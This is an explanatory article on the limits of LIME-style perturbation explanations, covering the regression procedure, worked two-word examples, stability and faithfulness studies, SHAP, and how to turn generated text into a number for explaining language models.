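# Limits of LIME-style perturbation explanations for generative and multimodal models

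## How LIME works and what it needs from a model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one output of a machine-learning model. It removes parts of the input in many random combinations, records how a number computed from the output changes, and fits a small linear regression to the results. Users read the regression coefficients as the importance of each part. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories and give each category a probability. "Local" means that an explanation covers one input and its close variants, and "model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's outputs, not access to its internal workings.

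In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training set. LIME revealed a flaw that could not be detected from the accuracy figure alone. The predictions rested partly on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class.

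Researchers have since applied the procedure to models that write text, edit pictures or answer questions about images. For example, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) applies one variant to both language models and image editors. A common view is that such explanations are stable for text prompts and ill-posed elsewhere. "Ill-posed" has an exact meaning in mathematics, and testing this view means checking what each step of the procedure requires.

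### The procedure

The user first chooses the units, the parts of the input that LIME keeps or removes as a whole. In text these are usually words. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues used super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. The model may work with different quantities, such as the vectors that represent words in a neural network, but the explanation refers only to the units because people can read them. The choice of units limits what an explanation can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the presence or absence of super-pixels cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the sepia tone covers the whole picture.

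LIME then draws masks, which are lists of zeros and ones with one entry per unit, where 1 means "keep" and 0 means "remove". *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the default text program does this. For a document with d distinct words, the program draws a number s from 1 to d, each equally likely, and then picks s words at random to remove. If it picks "good" and the word appears ten times, it removes all ten instances. Applying a mask to the input produces an altered copy called a perturbation. For images, the program greys out the removed super-pixels.

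Next, LIME runs the model on every perturbation and records the target, the single number that the regression has to predict. With a classifier, the target is normally the probability of one category. Importance depends on the target, so an image that could belong to several categories has several explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues ran an image classifier on a photograph, and its top three categories were "electric guitar" (probability 0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). Each category had its own set of important patches.

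The default text program uses 5,000 perturbations. On a laptop in 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds with that many perturbations, while explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes. Almost all of the time is spent querying the model.

Perturbations that resemble the original count for more in the regression. In the default text version, the weight of a perturbation depends only on the fraction of distinct words missing from it:

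π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

Here s is the number of removed words, d is the number of distinct words in the document, and ν is the kernel width, which controls how quickly the weight falls. With the default ν = 0.25, the weight is about 0.98 when a tenth of the words are removed, 0.50 when half are removed, and 0.0003 when all are removed.

Finally, LIME fits the surrogate, a simple model that imitates the large one near the original input. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

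Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The index i runs over the perturbations and j over the units. The entry zᵢⱼ is 1 if perturbation i contains unit j and 0 otherwise, yᵢ is the target for perturbation i, and πᵢ is its weight. β₀ is the intercept, the surrogate's prediction when every unit is missing, and βⱼ is the coefficient of unit j. The last term penalizes large coefficients, and λ sets its strength. This is weighted ridge regression, which becomes weighted least squares when λ = 0. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the default λ = 1 has little effect with thousands of perturbations and only a few dozen words.

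Keeping a unit raises the surrogate's prediction if its coefficient is positive and lowers it if the coefficient is negative. To limit the length of the explanation, the original method selects a fixed number of units with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits the regression on those units.

### A two-word example

Suppose that a classifier rates the review "great film", and that the target is the probability it gives to "positive". Let z₁ stand for "great" and z₂ for "film", and suppose that the classifier happens to follow the rule 0.1 + 0.6z₁ + 0.2z₂. LIME has no access to this rule. It only has the model's answers to the four possible masks:

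| z₁ | z₂ | Remaining text | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | great film | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | great | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | film | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | (empty) | 0.1 |

With equal weights and no penalty, the least-squares coefficient of each word is the average target with the word minus the average target without it. For "great" this is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 − (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.6. For "film" it is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 − (0.7 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. The intercept is 0.1, so the regression recovers the rule exactly.

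Changing the weights makes no difference here because the recovered rule fits every row exactly, so its weighted squared error is zero, the lowest possible value, for any positive weights. The ridge penalty does matter when data are scarce. With λ = 1 and only these four rows, it shrinks the coefficients to 0.3 and 0.1, but with 1,250 copies of each row they are 0.5995 and 0.1998.

Few real models are additive in this way. When a model is not, no single set of coefficients fits every row, and the weights determine which rows the surrogate fits well. In one document that Mardaoui and Garreau examined, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive at any width above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

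### Conditions for a well-posed problem

In 1902 Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem: it has a solution, it has only one, and the solution changes continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these is ill-posed. Each condition has a counterpart in LIME.

LIME's least-squares fit always has a solution once every perturbation has a number attached to it, so any difficulty lies in obtaining those numbers. A classifier supplies a probability. For a model that returns a paragraph or a picture, the user must choose a scalarizer, a rule that turns the output into a number, and different scalarizers define different problems. The number must also be fixed for each perturbation. If the same perturbation gives a different answer on each run, the user has to specify which run, or which average over runs, the explanation concerns.

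Whether the coefficients are unique depends on both the units and the masks. Suppose LIME always kept or removed "great" and "film" together. The data would then consist of the values 0.9 and 0.1, which fix the sum of the two coefficients at 0.8 but not how it is divided. The pairs 0.6 and 0.2, 0.8 and 0, or 1.5 and −0.7 would all fit perfectly. A slight ridge penalty would pick out 0.4 and 0.4, since equal shares have the smallest sum of squares. That answer is unique, but the equal split comes from the penalty rather than the model's behaviour. Mathematicians call this kind of added assumption regularization, and it is legitimate as long as nobody treats the assumption as a finding about the model.

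Continuity requires that small changes in the data change the coefficients only slightly. A regression can meet this condition formally and still magnify small errors, which makes it well-posed but ill-conditioned. If 1,000 masks keep or remove the two words together and one more mask keeps "great" alone, the coefficients are unique, but the split between the two words depends on the model's output for that one mask. If that output is 0.8 when it should be 0.7, the coefficient of "great" rises from 0.6 to almost exactly 0.7, and the other word's falls from 0.2 to almost exactly 0.1. With 250 copies of each of the four possible masks, the same error in one output would move the coefficient of "great" by 0.0002.

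The sign change of "came" differs from all of these. At each kernel width, the regression may well have one solution that varies smoothly with the data. But "how important is this word?" does not specify a width, so a reader who is not told the width cannot know exactly what the coefficient measures. Including the width in the question removes the ambiguity but does not determine which width is right.

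### Generative and multimodal models

An autoregressive language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens already written. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) keeps LIME's regression almost unchanged for such models but replaces the class probability with a scalarizer, a function that maps the model's output to a single number.

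A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it in each of many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. The seed is the number that determines the noise, and the same prompt with two different seeds normally gives two different pictures.

A latent space is the space of internal vectors from which a generative model builds its outputs. Nearby vectors often produce similar images, but a single coordinate may not correspond to anything a person could name.

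A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces either text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph, or a score for how well a caption matches a picture. Its input has two kinds of unit, words and image regions, and its output may depend on combinations of them.

Many of these models use cross-attention, an operation through which one stream of tokens takes in information from another. An image generator computes a weight for every word of the prompt at each position in the image, and each position takes in information from the words in proportion to those weights. LIME does not use these weights because it works only with inputs and outputs.

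### Fit, stability and faithfulness

Fit is how well the surrogate predicts the target. *OptiLIME* (2020) measures it with R squared, the share of the variation in the target that the surrogate accounts for. R squared is one minus the ratio of the sum of the surrogate's squared errors to the sum of the target's squared deviations from its mean, with LIME's weights applied to both sums. The two-word example has an R squared of 1. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that a model could be too non-linear for any linear surrogate, even close to the original input, and suggested estimating how good the approximation is and showing the estimate to the user. A low R squared is a warning that the coefficients summarise the model's behaviour badly, but even a high one does not show that a second run would give the same coefficients.

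Stability means how little LIME's coefficients change when it redraws the masks, when the random seed changes, or when someone trivially rewords the input. The effect of redrawing the masks is the easiest to measure. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with each run selecting five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. This result is evidence against the original LIME paper's claim that the weights make the method fairly robust to sampling noise. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) goes further and describes LIME as unstable by design, because each call generates a new set of neighbours.

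Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, for a bounded target, the coefficients of the text version of LIME settle around a fixed vector as the number of perturbations grows. Variation between runs is then sampling error, which more queries reduce. However, their theorem overstates the number of perturbations needed by too much to guide practice. Its estimate grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes a factor of e^(10/ν²), which is e^160 at the default width ν. *S-LIME* instead proposes increasing the number of perturbations until a statistical test indicates that the selection of features is stable.

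*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two indices that measure how much explanations vary between runs. The Variables Stability Index is the number of features that two runs both selected, divided by the number of features in an explanation and averaged over all pairs of runs. The Coefficients Stability Index measures whether a feature's coefficients agree between runs, within their statistical uncertainty. A user needs both because two runs can select the same words but give them different weights.

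More samples do not help when a slight change to the input produces a different explanation. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) searched the neighbourhood of an input for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. On a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, LIME's explanations of a linear classifier were stable, but its explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. On handwritten digits, a little noise barely changed the classifier's probability but sometimes changed LIME's explanation greatly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add that if the model relies on unstable details of the input, an explanation meant for debugging should perhaps show this.

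An explanation is faithful if the units it ranks as important actually drive the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will always differ from the model's behaviour on some inputs.

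LIME can be tested on models whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the important words on two sets of product reviews. In another experiment, they deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing LIME's explanations and 25 mentioned it afterwards. Both experiments are good evidence that LIME can find a real cause, but they used classifiers with a clear target and recognisable units, so they do not show what happens when either is missing.

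For models without a known answer, researchers often use the deletion test: they remove units in order of claimed importance and measure how fast the output changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defines a version for image classifiers that plots the class probability as pixels are removed and uses the area under the curve as the score. A faithful ranking should make the probability fall early, so a smaller area is better. In the two-word example, removing "great" first lowers the target from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.1, giving an area of 0.4. Removing "film" first lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.1, giving an area of 0.6. Monteiro Paes and colleagues plot the size of the change in the output instead of the remaining probability, so in their results a larger area is better.

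The deletion test shares a weakness with LIME, since both must replace what they remove. Petsiuk and colleagues filled deleted regions with a constant value rather than blurring them, because a good classifier could often reconstruct small blurred regions from their surroundings. In the reverse test, which adds pixels in order of importance and measures how fast the probability rises, a constant background can cause a different problem, because an oval patch on a blank canvas might lead the classifier to answer "balloon". For that test the researchers started from a heavily blurred copy of the image, which makes the problem less severe. A good deletion score therefore shows that the ranking predicts how the model reacts to one kind of damage. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests also assume that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another.

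### SHAP

Many later studies use LIME alongside SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) developed from a concept in game theory in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The Shapley value of a unit is its average contribution to the target over all orders of adding the units to an empty input. In the two-word example, "great" adds 0.6 whether it comes before or after "film", so its Shapley value is 0.6. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores and the baseline add up exactly to the target for the original input; a missing unit has a score of zero; and if a model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the unit's score does not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three properties.

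Lundberg and Lee also showed that a regression on the same kind of masks produces Shapley values with the right weights. A mask that keeps k of M units gets a weight of (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on the empty and full inputs. With ten units, a mask that keeps one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. SHAP therefore weights masks that keep nearly nothing as heavily as masks that keep nearly everything, whereas LIME concentrates its weight on the latter.

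LIME and SHAP agree when the target is additive. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that when units interact, so that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects, the choice of weights significantly changes how the scores divide the effect. Suppose the target is 1 when both words of a two-word review are present and 0 otherwise. SHAP divides the total change of 1 between the words, giving each 0.5. LIME's regression over the four masks, with its default text weights and a negligible penalty, gives each word a coefficient close to 1 because the empty review gets very little weight. These coefficients describe the effect of removing either word from the original review.

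## Text prompts: why leaving out words gives a solvable regression

A text prompt supplies most of what LIME needs on the input side. It is a finite list of readable units, usually words, and deleting any of them leaves a string of text that a language model will accept. A prompt of 12 distinct words has 2¹² = 4,096 possible masks, fewer than the default 5,000 perturbations, so a program could run them all. A prompt of 30 distinct words has about a billion masks, but the regression estimates only 31 numbers (one per word, plus the intercept), so 5,000 perturbations provide about 160 observations for each. In longer prompts, treating whole sentences as units keeps the list short.

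The regression also needs a target, which we assume for now is one fixed number for each perturbed prompt, such as a classifier's probability. Instability could then come only from new masks or reworded text.

### The sampling error of a coefficient

The simplest case has balanced masks. A program draws n masks, each word is present in half of them, and the presence of one word is unrelated to the presence of any other. With equal weights, a word's coefficient is the same difference between two averages as in the "great film" example, because the effects of the other words cancel. Each average covers n/2 perturbations. If s² is the variance that the surrogate leaves unexplained, each average has a variance of s²/(n/2) = 2s²/n, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two:

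Var(βⱼ) ≈ 4s²/n

With s = 0.2 and n = 100, the variance is 0.0016 and the standard error, its square root, is 0.04. A coefficient of 0.3 would be easy to distinguish from zero, but a coefficient of 0.05 would not. Halving the standard error takes four times as many perturbations.

For a deterministic model, s is the part of the target that no sum of separate word effects can reproduce. It is not measurement noise, because the model gives the same output for the same text every time. Each new set of masks samples s differently. If the target is exactly additive, s is zero, and any set of masks that separates the words gives the same coefficients.

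LIME's default masks are somewhat less efficient than balanced ones. LIME first draws the number of words to remove, so a mask that keeps one word tends to keep others, and the correlation between the presence of any two words is about 1/3. For a long text, this raises the variance to about 6s²/n. The default weights give heavily cut texts little influence, which raises the variance further, to roughly 8s²/n if the surrogate's errors are about equally large for all masks. With s = 0.2, the standard error is then about 0.057 at 100 perturbations and 0.008 at 5,000.

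### What the coefficients converge to

A small sampling error shows that the coefficients converge, but not to what values. Mardaoui and Garreau derived an exact formula for these limits. Their analysis assumes a bounded target and omits the ridge penalty and feature selection. It also assumes that the model receives each document as a TF-IDF vector, which scores each word by how frequent it is in the document and how rare it is in other documents.

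The formula simplifies when the kernel width is very large, so that all perturbations count equally. For a document with d distinct words, where d is large, the coefficient of word j is then approximately

βⱼ ≈ 3 × { E[f | word j kept] − (1/d) Σₖ≠ⱼ E[f | word k kept] }

Here f is the target and E[f | word j kept] is its average over the masks that keep word j. A word gets a high coefficient if the target is higher when that word is present than when a typical other word is present. For example, suppose a model returns 1 if the text contains "food" and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1 over the masks that keep "food" and about 2/3 over the masks that keep some other word, since masks that keep one word tend to keep others. Multiplying the difference of 1/3 by 3 gives "food" the correct coefficient of 1.

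If a model is the sum of two smaller models, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs, up to sampling error. An analysis of single decision trees therefore extends to random forests, which average many trees.

One tree that Mardaoui and Garreau studied returns 1 if a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". With a very wide kernel and a long review, their formulas give "food" a coefficient of about 0.7, "about" and "everything" about 0.2 each, and all other words nearly zero. When they ran LIME 100 times with its default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, the coefficients closely matched the formulas' predictions for the default width.

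For the same tree, all three coefficients fall towards zero as the kernel width shrinks. Texts that lack only one or two words come to dominate the fit, and removing any single word from a review that contains all three leaves the target at 1. The coefficients are correct with a wide or narrow kernel, but a narrow one measures a word's effect when nearly all the other words are present, rather than when much of the review is missing. The default width is fairly wide, since texts missing half their words still carry considerable weight.

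For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the model's own coefficient for that word and the word's TF-IDF score in the document. The factor exceeds 1 because every TF-IDF vector is rescaled to length 1, so deleting words raises the scores of those that remain. Mardaoui and Garreau derived this result for an infinitely wide kernel, but it also matched LIME's output at the default width on a document with 29 distinct words.

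These reassuring results concern simple models. Convergence requires only that the model return a bounded number for each mask, so it should also hold for a neural network that takes word order into account. But the theory does not establish that the limiting coefficients describe such a network well. Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg had earlier analysed LIME on tabular data and, as Mardaoui and Garreau report, found that some settings reduce a feature's coefficient to zero.

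### Redrawing the masks

Even so, researchers who test LIME on text keep reporting instability. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes the method as popular despite documented instability across repeated runs. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists several possible causes of instability: minor changes in the input, the perturbation process, sampling, repeated runs and the underlying model.

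Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, first tested how the number of perturbations affects LIME's explanations. They explained the predictions of three text classifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, using between 1,000 and 7,000 perturbations, and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82.0% for tweets averaging 11 words, 84.0% for descriptions of medical symptoms averaging 29 words, and 71.5% for film reviews averaging 230 words. With fewer than about 4,000 perturbations, small changes in the number used considerably altered the explanations for film reviews. They argue that earlier work greatly overstated LIME's instability because it used only 500 perturbations.

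These differences can occur even when the coefficients converge, because small errors in the coefficients can change their ranking. Suppose two words have true coefficients of 0.100 and 0.095, each estimated with a standard error of 0.008. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.011, so the words appear in the wrong order in about a third of runs. Reducing that standard error to half the true difference would take about 100,000 perturbations. A long review contains many words with small and similar coefficients, so its ranking keeps changing at sample sizes that are large enough for a tweet.

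### Rewording the text

Burger and colleagues then built XAIFooler, a program that searches for rewordings that change the explanation but not the predicted class. It leaves common function words and the top-ranked words alone and sorts the rest by how much the prediction changes when each is removed. It goes through them in that order, trying close synonyms of the same part of speech and keeping those that make the explanation less similar to the original. It may replace up to a tenth of the words, or three words in a short text. In one patient's description of symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint", from "joint pain", from third place to eleventh in the explanation.

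The table gives the share of top-ranked words that stayed at the top for the DistilBERT classifier. The experiment compared the top five words of film reviews, the top three of symptom descriptions and the top two of tweets.

| Texts | Masks redrawn, text unchanged | Random synonyms | Synonyms found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Symptom descriptions | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
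| Tweets | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

On film reviews, replacing words with random synonyms changed the top five no more than redrawing the masks did. Only replacements chosen by a search program changed it more. On tweets, random replacements changed the top five almost as much as the chosen ones, but three replaced words can be a quarter of a tweet. The experiment therefore shows that someone who wants to manipulate a LIME explanation often can, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary rewording changes explanations of long texts.

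It also leaves open whether LIME or the classifier is responsible. XAIFooler preserves the predicted class but not the probability, and a classifier may really rely on different words after a rewording. Burger and colleagues say they do not know how much the classifier contributes.

Measured instability depends heavily on the similarity measure used to compare two rankings. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, ran the attack with nine similarity measures and counted it as a success when similarity fell to a chosen threshold. With a 50% threshold, the success rate on the symptom descriptions was 2% under one measure and 100% under another.

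One of their examples shows how this happens. The original explanation ranks "heartburn", "eat", "vomit" and "choking" highest, in that order. After the program changes "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked", the order is "heartburn", "choking", "puked", "eat". Rank-biased overlap, the measure that guides XAIFooler, compares the top word of each list, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and gives less weight to each longer comparison:

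RBO = (1 − p) Σₖ pᵏ⁻¹ · (number of words shared by the two top-k lists) / k

The shared fractions for the first four comparisons are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 3/4. With p = 0.5, the full sum is 0.75, mostly because the top word is unchanged. A version of Kendall's tau, which here counts the positions where the two lists differ, gives the same pair a similarity of 0.10. This measure is so strict that redrawing the masks is enough to make an attack "succeed".

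The standard measures all treat "vomit" and "puked" as unrelated words, so swapping one for the other counts as a change in the explanation even if LIME gives both the same importance. Burger and colleagues propose giving partial credit for synonyms. This corrects the stability measure and leaves LIME unchanged. Without it, a stability score mixes real changes in importance with changes in vocabulary.

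Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, look for the fewest replacements that push similarity below a threshold. Their genetic algorithm keeps, combines and mutates the most successful rewordings. In one example, replacing only "play" with "toy" in "while i play tennis" moved "tennis" from seventh place to first and cut the rank-biased overlap to 28.9%, without changing the predicted class. But few readers would call this a trivial rewording, and it may be reasonable for the classifier to treat the sentence differently.

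### Weights that leave almost no data

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace much of LIME's instability on images to the weights it gives perturbations. In the image kernel they analyse, each removed patch divides a perturbation's weight by e^(1/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. At σ = 0.25, a perturbation that lacks one patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one that lacks ten of 20 patches about 10⁻⁷⁰. If every mask is equally likely, only about two in 100,000 remove fewer than two of the 20 patches. Almost all perturbations therefore have negligible weight, so the ridge penalty dominates and shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

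GLIME instead draws masks in proportion to their weights and then counts them all equally. It keeps each unit independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). Its coefficients converge to the same limit as LIME's, but much sooner. On ImageNet photographs, Tan and colleagues obtained stable explanations from GLIME with 200 to 400 perturbations, while LIME's lists of the 20 most important patches still had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4 after more than 2,000. The Jaccard index is the number of patches that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either.

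The tiny weights are specific to that kernel. Weights fall far more slowly with LIME's default text kernel, which makes a text explanation somewhat less precise but leaves the data usable. Tan and colleagues also compared LIME and GLIME on 100 film reviews and found GLIME more stable at every width they tried.

The results at the narrowest width, σ = 0.25, need careful interpretation. By its formula, GLIME removes a given unit about once in nine million draws at this width, so a few hundred perturbations would be almost entirely unaltered copies of the input. Two such runs may agree because neither contains any evidence that separates the units. On the photographs, the Jaccard index with 128 perturbations was 0.952 at this width and 0.596 at σ = 0.5, as expected if part of the agreement came from this lack of evidence.

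### Broken text

Better sampling does not help if the model's answers to the perturbed texts are misleading. Deleting words can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". Training on complete sentences does little to teach a classifier how to respond to such fragments, which are out of distribution (unlike the training data). Even if LIME measures the responses to fragments precisely, its coefficients may be a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary sentences.

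Replacing a word keeps the sentence fluent but brings in new meaning. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was terrible" a probability of 0.95 of being negative. If "awful" replaces "terrible", the probability stays at 0.95 and the word seems not to matter. If "great" replaces it, the probability drops to 0.05 and the word seems decisive. If the two replacements are used equally often, the average probability without "terrible" is 0.50, so the word's coefficient is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. The coefficient therefore depends on both the classifier and the choice of substitutes.

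Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, try to control this choice. Their program draws masks and prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments, to write one fluent sentence per mask, filling only the gaps and leaving the other words unchanged. For half of the masks, the language model chooses words that preserve the classifier's label. For the other half, it tries to change the label, and the prompt forbids synonyms of important masked words. The program then fits a weighted linear regression to 20 of these sentences. An earlier method, LLiMe, lets a language model paraphrase the whole text, so several words change at once and the regression cannot separate their effects.

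To compare the methods, the researchers asked people to mark the words that justified each label, or used existing marks. They tested the methods on 50 sentences from each of three tasks, all labelled correctly by a BERT classifier. The score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen marked word above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random ranking would score 0.5. Partition SHAP estimates Shapley values by removing words, and Integrated Gradients uses the classifier's internal derivatives.

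| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on every task, and Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results to broken text. That explanation is not enough for toxic language and grammar, where LIME scored below the roughly 0.5 expected from a method given only noise. Reversing LIME's ranking would score 0.664 and 0.745 on these tasks, which is better than LIME-LLM. The comparison may have mixed up the sign of the coefficients or the class they referred to. Partition SHAP also removes words but stayed above chance, which also suggests that deletion alone did not cause the failure. The kernel width may also have contributed.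 Mihaila and colleagues give LIME's default as 0.75, but the default text program uses 0.25, written as 25 in its code.

Agreement with human marks tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. This gives LIME-LLM an advantage, because a language model writes the replacements and the masks are more likely to cover words that already seem influential, such as strong sentiment words. The score also depends on which language model is used. On toxic language, it was 0.550 with GPT-4.1 and 0.659 with Gemini 3 Flash.

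Twenty sentences are also very few for a regression. Even with balanced masks and s = 0.2, the formula gives a standard error of 0.089. For a sentence of 20 distinct words, the regression must estimate 21 coefficients from 20 observations, so it has no unique solution without a penalty. Fluent replacements may well make each query more informative, but the regression still needs enough queries.

*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) goes further and lets a generative model alter the whole input. It deals with images, but the difficulty is the same. The altered copies should resemble real data, differ enough from one another to cover the classifier's possible responses, and stay close to the original. These aims conflict because very close copies are realistic but reveal little.

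One version of POMELO uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that converts an image into a vector and can convert the vector back exactly. POMELO moves the vector partway towards a random one and decodes the result. Another version adds noise to the image and uses a diffusion model to remove it with slight random variations. Since every region changes to some extent, POMELO describes the copy with a number between 0 and 1 for each region instead of a mask of zeros and ones. The number is lower the more the region's pixels have changed, and POMELO fits the linear surrogate to these numbers.

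This approach requires the classifier's training data, or similar data, to train the generator, so the explanation also depends on that data. Ademi and colleagues say that POMELO explains the model and the data distribution together, and they count it as an advantage that features which occur together in real images also change together. However, this correlation makes the regression's coefficient estimates less precise. If two units have a correlation of ρ across the perturbations, the variance of each coefficient is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the units were uncorrelated. At ρ = 0.9 the standard error more than doubles, from 0.04 to about 0.09 in the earlier example. Deleting words at random produces strange texts, but it also lets the regression separate the words' effects.

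### When "stable" is justified

LIME's coefficients on text change little when the masks are redrawn if the user fixes the text, the model, the target, the units, the method of removal and the kernel width, if each perturbation has one definite target value, and if there are many more perturbations than units. The user can estimate s from the surrogate's errors in a first run, then calculate whether the standard error is small enough for the intended claim. With a standard error of 0.008, it is safe to report that a coefficient of 0.3 is positive, but not that a word with a coefficient of 0.100 matters more than one with 0.095. The user can check this calculation by repeating the run a few times with new masks.

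Stability under rewording needs a separate test. It should compare the effects of redrawing the masks on the unchanged text, substituting random synonyms, and searching adversarially for rewordings, and it should record how much the target itself changed. A user who wants to draw conclusions about ordinary sentences can also repeat the explanation, replacing words fluently instead of deleting them. If the two methods rank different words at the top, the explanation has to state how the words were removed, because the ranking depends on it.

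## Turning generated text into a number

A language model returns text rather than a probability, so the user needs a scalarizer, a function that converts the text to a number, before LIME can fit its regression. The choice of scalarizer determines which changes in the text count. Suppose a prompt asks for "a short funny story about a dog", and removing "funny" changes the story's tone but not its length. "Funny" is then important if the scalarizer measures tone but unimportant if it measures length.

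### Scoring the original output

If the model reveals its token probabilities, no new text is necessary. The program feeds the original output back to the model under each perturbed prompt and reads off how probable each of its tokens would have been. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(y°ₜ | x, y°₁, …, y°ₜ₋₁)

Here x is the perturbed prompt, y° is the original output, ℓ is that output's length in tokens, and t indexes those tokens. When ℓ = 1, the formula gives the log probability of a single class, as in ordinary text classification.

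Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 under the original prompt. The mean log probability is −0.34. If removing a word from the prompt lowers the first probability to 0.3 and doesn't change the others, the mean falls to −0.71. In a 100-token answer, the same drop in one token's probability would lower the mean by only 0.011, and small changes in the other 99 tokens' probabilities could easily outweigh it.

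For a fixed model, this target has one value for every mask, so the results on sampling error for classifiers also apply here. But it measures support for the exact wording. If a perturbed prompt shifts probability from the original "The movie was great" to "The film was excellent", the score falls even though the verdict is the same. The score also conditions each token on the earlier tokens of the answer. After "New", the token "York" may be almost certain whatever the prompt contains, so the words of the prompt get little credit for it.

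Captum, Meta's open-source explanation library, sums the log probabilities instead of averaging them (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*). The original output has the same length ℓ for every mask, so the sum is always ℓ times the mean. Without a penalty, summing makes every coefficient ℓ times as large and doesn't change the ranking.

In one Captum example, the prompt says that Dave lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and is a lawyer, and the output lists his interests as "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". Captum treated the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as units and estimated a Shapley value for each unit and each interest. The city scored +1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These scores are on a log scale, so 1.08 corresponds to multiplying the probability by about 2.9, and −0.88 to multiplying it by about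 0.42. The three scores add up to −0.07, so using the whole list as a single target would have made the city look almost irrelevant.

### Comparing a new output with the original

Many commercial models return only text. Even a service that reveals the probabilities of the few likeliest tokens may not be enough, because a perturbed prompt can make the original tokens very unlikely. In that case the model has to write a new output y for each perturbed prompt, and the scalarizer compares y with the original y°. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several ways of doing this:

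- Embedding similarity converts each text into a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
- BERTScore gives every token a vector that depends on its context, matches the tokens of the two texts by cosine similarity, and combines the matches into one score.
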